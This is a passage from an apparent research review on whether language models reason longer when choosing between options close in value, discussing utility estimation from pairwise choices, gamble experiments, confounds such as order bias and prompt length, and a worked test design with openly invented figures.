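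These moral studies compare output lengths with and without thinking, not between contested and clear cases, so they don't show whether models write more about such balanced cases. For example, Lee and colleagues report averages of 674.5 output tokens for models that think and 142.8 for those that don't. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gives an average reasoning length for each of five models over 100 scenarios, from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

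When they answered without thinking, Madur's five models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios, including harmless taboos and the torture of a suspect to find a bomb. He has released the 2,963 responses, so other researchers could check whether the chains were longer on average for those 21 than for the other 79. If they were, that would show that chains are longer where models disagree with each other. To test whether chains are longer on close judgements, researchers would have to sort the scenarios by how often each model contradicted itself, and Madur's three attempts per scenario are too few for that. Each model's yes-or-no verdict varied on at most 7 scenarios, partly because he set three of the models to always choose the most likely token.

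## Choices that express a model's own preferences

Davidson found longer chains of thought for closer pairs of posts, but the models were applying a policy someone else had written. A model can also choose for itself, for example between two tasks to do next, two outcomes for the world, or a gamble and a sure sum. No study published by 7 October 2026 appears to establish whether models reason longer in such choices when the options are closer in value. Some researchers have estimated how much models value different options, and others have varied the value gap between gambles, but they don't seem to have related either to reasoning length.

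### Estimating value differences from choices

To find out whether length depends on the value difference, a researcher first has to measure the difference. Most recent work follows a method from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues:

1. Write a list of options, such as tasks or outcomes.
2. Show the model two options at a time and make it choose one, for many pairs and usually many times per pair.
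3. Record how often it chooses each option.
4. Find the set of values that best reproduces these shares.

The last step uses a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The utility of each option $o$ varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu(o)$, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. In the version that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses, every option varies independently with the same standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, so

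$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A value difference of 1 means that the model chooses the better option 76 per cent of the time, a difference of 2 means 92 per cent, and a difference of 3 means 98 per cent. The values also have to be consistent across pairs. If the model chooses A over B and B over C 76 per cent of the time each, it should choose A over C 92 per cent of the time.

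*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes a large data set of this kind, for which researchers asked a model about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each. Ten answers are weak evidence about a single pair, since an indifferent model would choose the same option at least seven times out of ten in about a third of cases. The estimates are more precise than ten answers would allow because each scenario appears in 1,430 answers.

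*Pre-training interventions* used a procedure that required less compute, with 500 concepts and only 12,500 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs. Instead of repeating each question, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer. This works less well for a reasoning model, because its chain of thought has usually settled the answer before the model gives it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. A researcher would have to rerun the whole chain repeatedly to see how often the model chose each option.

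*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested its estimates on choices that were not used to fit them. All 28 sets of values, each for one model and one type of outcome, predicted more than 85 per cent of these choices correctly. This is only limited reassurance for a study of reasoning length, because most randomly chosen pairs are far apart in value and easy to predict. Such a study depends most on near-ties, where even perfect values would predict only slightly more than half of the choices.

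The same researchers tested whether a model does better work when it could bring about an outcome the model prefers. They told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won a competition, then compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. They report a gap between the fitted values and this behaviour. Values that predict a model's choices well may therefore fail to predict its other behaviour, possibly including how long it reasons.

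### Gambles with a known gap

With gambles, researchers can set the difference in expected value between the options. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between a sure sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, for amounts up to £12. For gambles with only possible gains or only possible losses, half of the sure sums were within 20 per cent of the gamble's expected value. For instance, an even chance of £7 or nothing has an expected value of £3.50, so choosing between it and a sure £3 or £4 would be hard.

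Five of the models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10 per cent of the time when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure sum, taking the gamble only 11 to 38 per cent of the time.

A model can therefore prefer one option even when both have the same expected value. If it takes the gamble 11 per cent of the time on every such question, it values the sure sum more by about 1.75 on the scale above. If models reason longer when options are closer in value to them, this model's longest chains should come when the gamble's expected value is somewhat higher than the sure sum. A researcher who looked for a peak at equal expected value could miss it.

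Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, fitted a curve to the choices of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model:

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\tau\,\Delta EV + b)}}$$

Here $\Delta EV$ is the expected value of the gamble minus the sure sum, $\tau$ is the model's sensitivity to this difference, and $b$ is any general leaning towards gambling. The curve rose steeply around a difference of zero, so the model's choices were nearly deterministic except when the two options were worth almost the same. But when it chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds and the same expected value, it strongly preferred the known odds.

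*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, presented in several ways. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for ordinary chat models and 0.14 for people. The figure for people is probably so low because the researchers selected gambles on which people are known not to maximise expected payoff.

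Ge and colleagues compared related models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models maximised expected gains even when nothing in the prompt asked them to. A reasoning model may therefore treat a gamble as an arithmetic problem with a correct answer. If its chains of thought were longer when the expected values were close, it could have been checking a calculation rather than hesitating between competing preferences.

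A model's values are also hard to estimate when it nearly always makes the same choice. If a model chooses the same option in 20 out of 20 runs, the value difference could be anything above about 1.5. In a second experiment by Marks and Vollberg, about trading shares, models chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99 per cent of the time in most conditions. Such choices barely distinguish a small gap from a large one, so a researcher would have to use the monetary difference between the options instead.

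In some conditions, Marks and Vollberg stored the models' reasoning when the provider returned it. They suggest reading it to see whether models mention feelings when they choose. Counting its tokens would give early evidence on whether its length depends on the gap.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

In the snack experiments, people rated each snack separately and the researchers took the value difference from the ratings. Marks and Vollberg's results suggest that this would go wrong with models. They asked how winning or losing various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted the ratings of gains with

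$$\text{rating} = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where $x$ is the amount in pounds. For GPT-5 nano, $\rho$ was 0.16 when the model rated each amount in a separate prompt, so winning ten times as much raised the rating by only about 45 per cent. When the model rated all the amounts together, $\rho$ was 0.98 and a tenfold gain raised the rating about 9.5 times.

The separate ratings would make £1 and £10 a fairly close pair, though choosing between them is presumably easy for any model. Most models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses when rating each amount separately, but this asymmetry largely disappeared in their choices. A study of chain-of-thought length should therefore estimate value differences from choices.

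### Two slot machines

Xiong and colleagues (July 2026) came closer to the question by having ten models choose between two slot machines. Reasoning length depended on how much the models had seen of each machine. They used a variation of the Horizon Task, which *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes in its standard form.

The player first makes four instructed choices and sees the reward from each. These choices are split evenly between the two machines in the equal condition and three to one in the unequal condition. The player then makes either one free choice or six.

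Suppose one machine has averaged 60 points and the other 50. The gap is 10 points in both conditions, but in the unequal condition the player knows much less about one of the machines. If chains differ in length between the conditions, something other than the closeness of the two averages could be the cause.

It might come from a conflict between immediate payout and information. When the lesser-known machine has the lower average and the player has six choices left, the better-known machine offers a better expected payout now, while the lesser-known one offers information that could improve later choices. With only one choice left, the information is useless, so the conflict disappears. To test the effect of how close the averages are, a researcher would vary the gap between them while keeping the information and the number of remaining choices fixed.

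### What else changes the length

To compare a 40 per cent chance of £12 with a sure sum, a model has to calculate that the gamble is worth £4.80, whether the sure sum is £4.70 or £1. If this calculation alone determined chain length, the length would not change with the gap in value between the options. If researchers create near-ties with awkward numbers, such as a 37 per cent chance of £13, the harder multiplication could make the chains longer and look like hesitation. Ge and colleagues also presented some gambles as lists of 20 or 100 past payouts, and averaging 100 payouts is likely to take more text than averaging 20.

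One way to separate calculation from choosing is to change the model's decision rule while keeping the numbers the same. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act as if afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the difference in expected value. If its chains of thought were still longest when that difference was near zero, the extra text would probably come from comparing the numbers, because the difference no longer affected the choice.

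Models may also add a standard statement that they have no preferences. If every chain contains this disclaimer, it flattens the slope a little, as any fixed text would. The problem is worse if the disclaimer appears mainly with sensitive outcomes and these happen to be close in value, because it could then create a slope by itself.

A model may also describe people when it explains its choice. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between a small sum in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. It switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. When asked why its choice had changed, the model referred in one reply to how humans tend to value rewards. If a chain of thought describes how people choose, its length may reflect what the model has learned about human hesitation and be only weak evidence of the model's own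 preferences.

When a model prefers neither option, their order can determine which it chooses. The invented figures below show how often three models choose option A when it is listed first and when it is listed second.

| Model | A listed first | A listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers A and leans towards the first option | 92% | 50% | 71% |

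If a researcher used only one order, the first model, which chooses by position, would seem to have a strong preference. Averaged over both orders, its choices match those of the second model, which chooses at random, though the first could follow its rule in very few tokens. Ge and colleagues measured order consistency as 1 minus the average change in the choice share when the options swap places, which gives 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The reasoning models they tested scored close to 1, while the chat models were much more sensitive to order.

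On Thurstone's scale, the third model's figures fit a value difference of 1 in favour of A and a lean of 1 towards the first position. These add up to 2 when A comes first and cancel out when A comes second. If closer choices lengthen reasoning, the same two options should therefore get longer chains when A comes second. This comparison needs no adjustment for wording or topic, but it fails if the order of the options affects only the final answer and not the reasoning before it.

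The last problem is circularity, which arises if researchers estimate a model's values from the same runs whose length they measure. Suppose a model chooses its preferred option 80 per cent of the time in each of two pairs, writing 300 tokens when it does and 500 when it doesn't. In ten runs of each pair, it happens to choose the preferred option nine times for the first pair and six times for the second, so the average lengths are 320 and 380 tokens. The options in the second pair look more evenly matched and its chains are longer, but both differences arise because that pair happened to have more of the unusual choices. Estimating the values from separate runs removes this false relationship.

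### A worked test

All the numbers in this example are invented. The options are 40 short tasks, such as translating a poem or summarising a contract, and the model chooses which to do next. Tasks avoid the need to calculate expected values. The test then goes as follows:

1. The researchers show the model all 780 pairs of tasks 20 times each, ten times in each order, and use the 15,600 choices to estimate the value of each task. The model reasons before every choice, because its preferences might be different without reasoning.
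2. They select 200 pairs with value differences spread evenly between 0 and 3.
3. They add 40 identical pairs, in which both options are the same task, and 40 dominated pairs, in which one option is a plainly worse version of the other.
4. They run each of these 280 pairs another 20 times, again in both orders, and count the reasoning tokens.
5. They take logarithms, average over the 20 runs and adjust for the length of the prompt.

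In the fourth step, the researchers need to count the tokens the model actually used. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) points out that the reasoning budget a user requests controls this number less directly than it seems to. The limit on response length also has to be generous. Ge and colleagues' limit of 1,024 tokens was enough for their purpose, but a limit that low could cut short or exclude the longest chains, which might be the ones about close pairs.

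If the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs of the same pair, the average of 20 runs has a standard deviation of 0.11.

The researchers can adjust for prompt length as in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. They should also adjust for the tasks themselves, since a contract may give the model more to write about than a poem in every pair where it appears. One regression can do both:

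$$\log L_{ij} = \alpha + f(|\mu_i - \mu_j|) + \gamma \log n_{ij} + t_i + t_j + \text{error}$$

$L_{ij}$ is the reasoning length for tasks $i$ and $j$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $t_i$ and $t_j$ measure how much each task generally lengthens or shortens the chain. The researchers should let $f$, the curve of interest, take any shape, because a straight line would hide a dip at zero.

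The table below shows the adjustment for prompt length in four pairs. It assumes $\gamma$ is 0.5, so a prompt that is 96 per cent longer produces a chain that is 40 per cent longer. The last column gives the expected chain length for a 100-token prompt.

| Pair | Value difference | Prompt tokens | Reasoning tokens | Adjusted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a poem or write a recipe | 0.2 | 100 | 560 | 560 |
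| Translate a poem or summarise a contract | 2.0 | 196 | 560 | 400 |
| Translate a poem or translate the same poem | 0 | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| Translate a poem or translate a garbled copy | 0.3 | 121 | 220 | 200 |

The first two pairs have chains of the same length, but the second has a much longer prompt. After the adjustment, the close pair takes 40 per cent more tokens than the distant one.

The identical pair shows how much the model writes, including restatements and disclaimers, when there is nothing to decide. With the dominated pair, the model also has to notice that one option is worse. The chains for these two pairs are much shorter than the first two chains, so most of the text in the first two seems to come from comparing the tasks rather than from a fixed routine.

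### Three possible curves

The next table gives three invented results for pairs of different tasks, after all adjustments. The second column follows from Thurstone's formula.

| Value difference | Better option chosen | Peak at zero | Dip at zero | Flat line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 620 | 350 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 580 | 560 | 455 |
| 1 | 76% | 500 | 520 | 445 |
| 2 | 92% | 400 | 410 | 450 |
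| 3 | 98% | 340 | 340 | 450 |

The simple drift-diffusion model predicts a peak at zero. Finding one would be the first good evidence that a model's reasoning lengthens when its own preferences are weak. It wouldn't prove that evidence accumulates to a boundary, because attribute search could produce the same curve. As with Davidson's posts, a single long chain would still be weak evidence of a close choice.

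A dip in chain length at zero difference in preference would suggest that the model stops early when it finds a tie. If only identical pairs had short chains, the model would be recognising an obvious tie, as people do with two identical banknotes. A dip for different tasks would be more surprising. A decision boundary that shrinks over time can't produce it alone, because ties would still take longest on average. The model would also have to recognise quickly that the tasks were equally good, or have a rule for ties. If the rule was to take the first option, swapping the tasks' order would reverse its choice.

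Researchers could easily miss a dip. If they fitted a straight line to the figures in the table, the correlation between value difference and length would be −0.99 for the peak but −0.40 for the dip, which looks like a weaker version of the same result. Errors in the estimated values would also make the dip look shallower. If the typical error in a value difference is 0.3, many pairs that seem exactly tied really differ by 0.2 or more, and so have longer chains than true ties.

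A flat line has several possible explanations. The model may go through the same routine for every pair. It may also choose an option before it starts to write, in which case the chain's length would depend on how much there is to say about the choice. Or the estimated values may be too inaccurate to reveal a slope.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for early decisions of this kind in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They could predict from a model's internal activations whether it would use a software tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning tokens. When they altered the activations to push against the decision, the model reasoned for longer, and its decision changed in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test.

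The longer reasoning could mean that the push brought the model closer to indifference, but disturbing a model's activations might lengthen its text for other reasons. Whether to use a tool also depends mostly on what the task requires rather than on the model's preferences, so the experiment would be worth repeating with choices between tasks or outcomes.

If a model's chains aren't longer for close pairs of tasks, researchers could also give it Davidson's pairs of posts. If its chains got longer for close pairs of posts, a general inability to adjust their length couldn't explain the result for tasks.

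### Conflict with a large value difference

A peak in chain-of-thought length at zero difference in value could come from conflict if the pairs close in value are also the ones in which each option has some advantage. To separate the effect of conflict from that of closeness, researchers need conflicted pairs in which one option is clearly better overall. In the invented example below, the model chooses which of two projects receives funding. Earlier runs have shown that it values each patient treated at 0.05 and every 1,000 trees planted at 0.5. The last two columns give the predicted lengths in tokens.

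| First project | Second project | Value difference | Conflict | If only closeness matters | If only conflict matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patients, 1,000 trees | 21 patients, 1,100 trees | 0.1 | No | 600 | 400 |
| 20 patients, 3,000 trees | 40 patients, 1,000 trees | 0 | Yes | 600 | 600 |
| 20 patients, 1,000 trees | 40 patients, 3,000 trees | 2 | No | 400 | 400 |
| 20 patients, 3,000 trees | 80 patients, 1,000 trees | 2 | Yes | 400 | 600 |

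The most useful comparison is between the bottom two rows. In both, the value difference is 2 and the projects differ in patients and trees, so the model has about the same number of facts to mention. Only the last pair requires it to give something up. If its chains of thought are longer for that pair, conflict lengthens reasoning even when the choice isn't close.

The two projects in the top row differ little in value, but it is easy to tell which is better. Thurstone's formula predicts that the model will pick the second project only 53 per cent of the time. The model would probably pick it almost every time, because it is better in both respects. The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the utilities of the two projects vary independently, although the projects are nearly the same. If chains are short for this pair and long for the one below it, length depends on how hard it is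 to tell which option is better, and a small value difference alone doesn't lengthen reasoning.

The comparison fails if the model doesn't care about trees, because the last pair would then involve no conflict for it. The earlier runs therefore also need to show that it chooses the project with more trees when the number of patients is the same.
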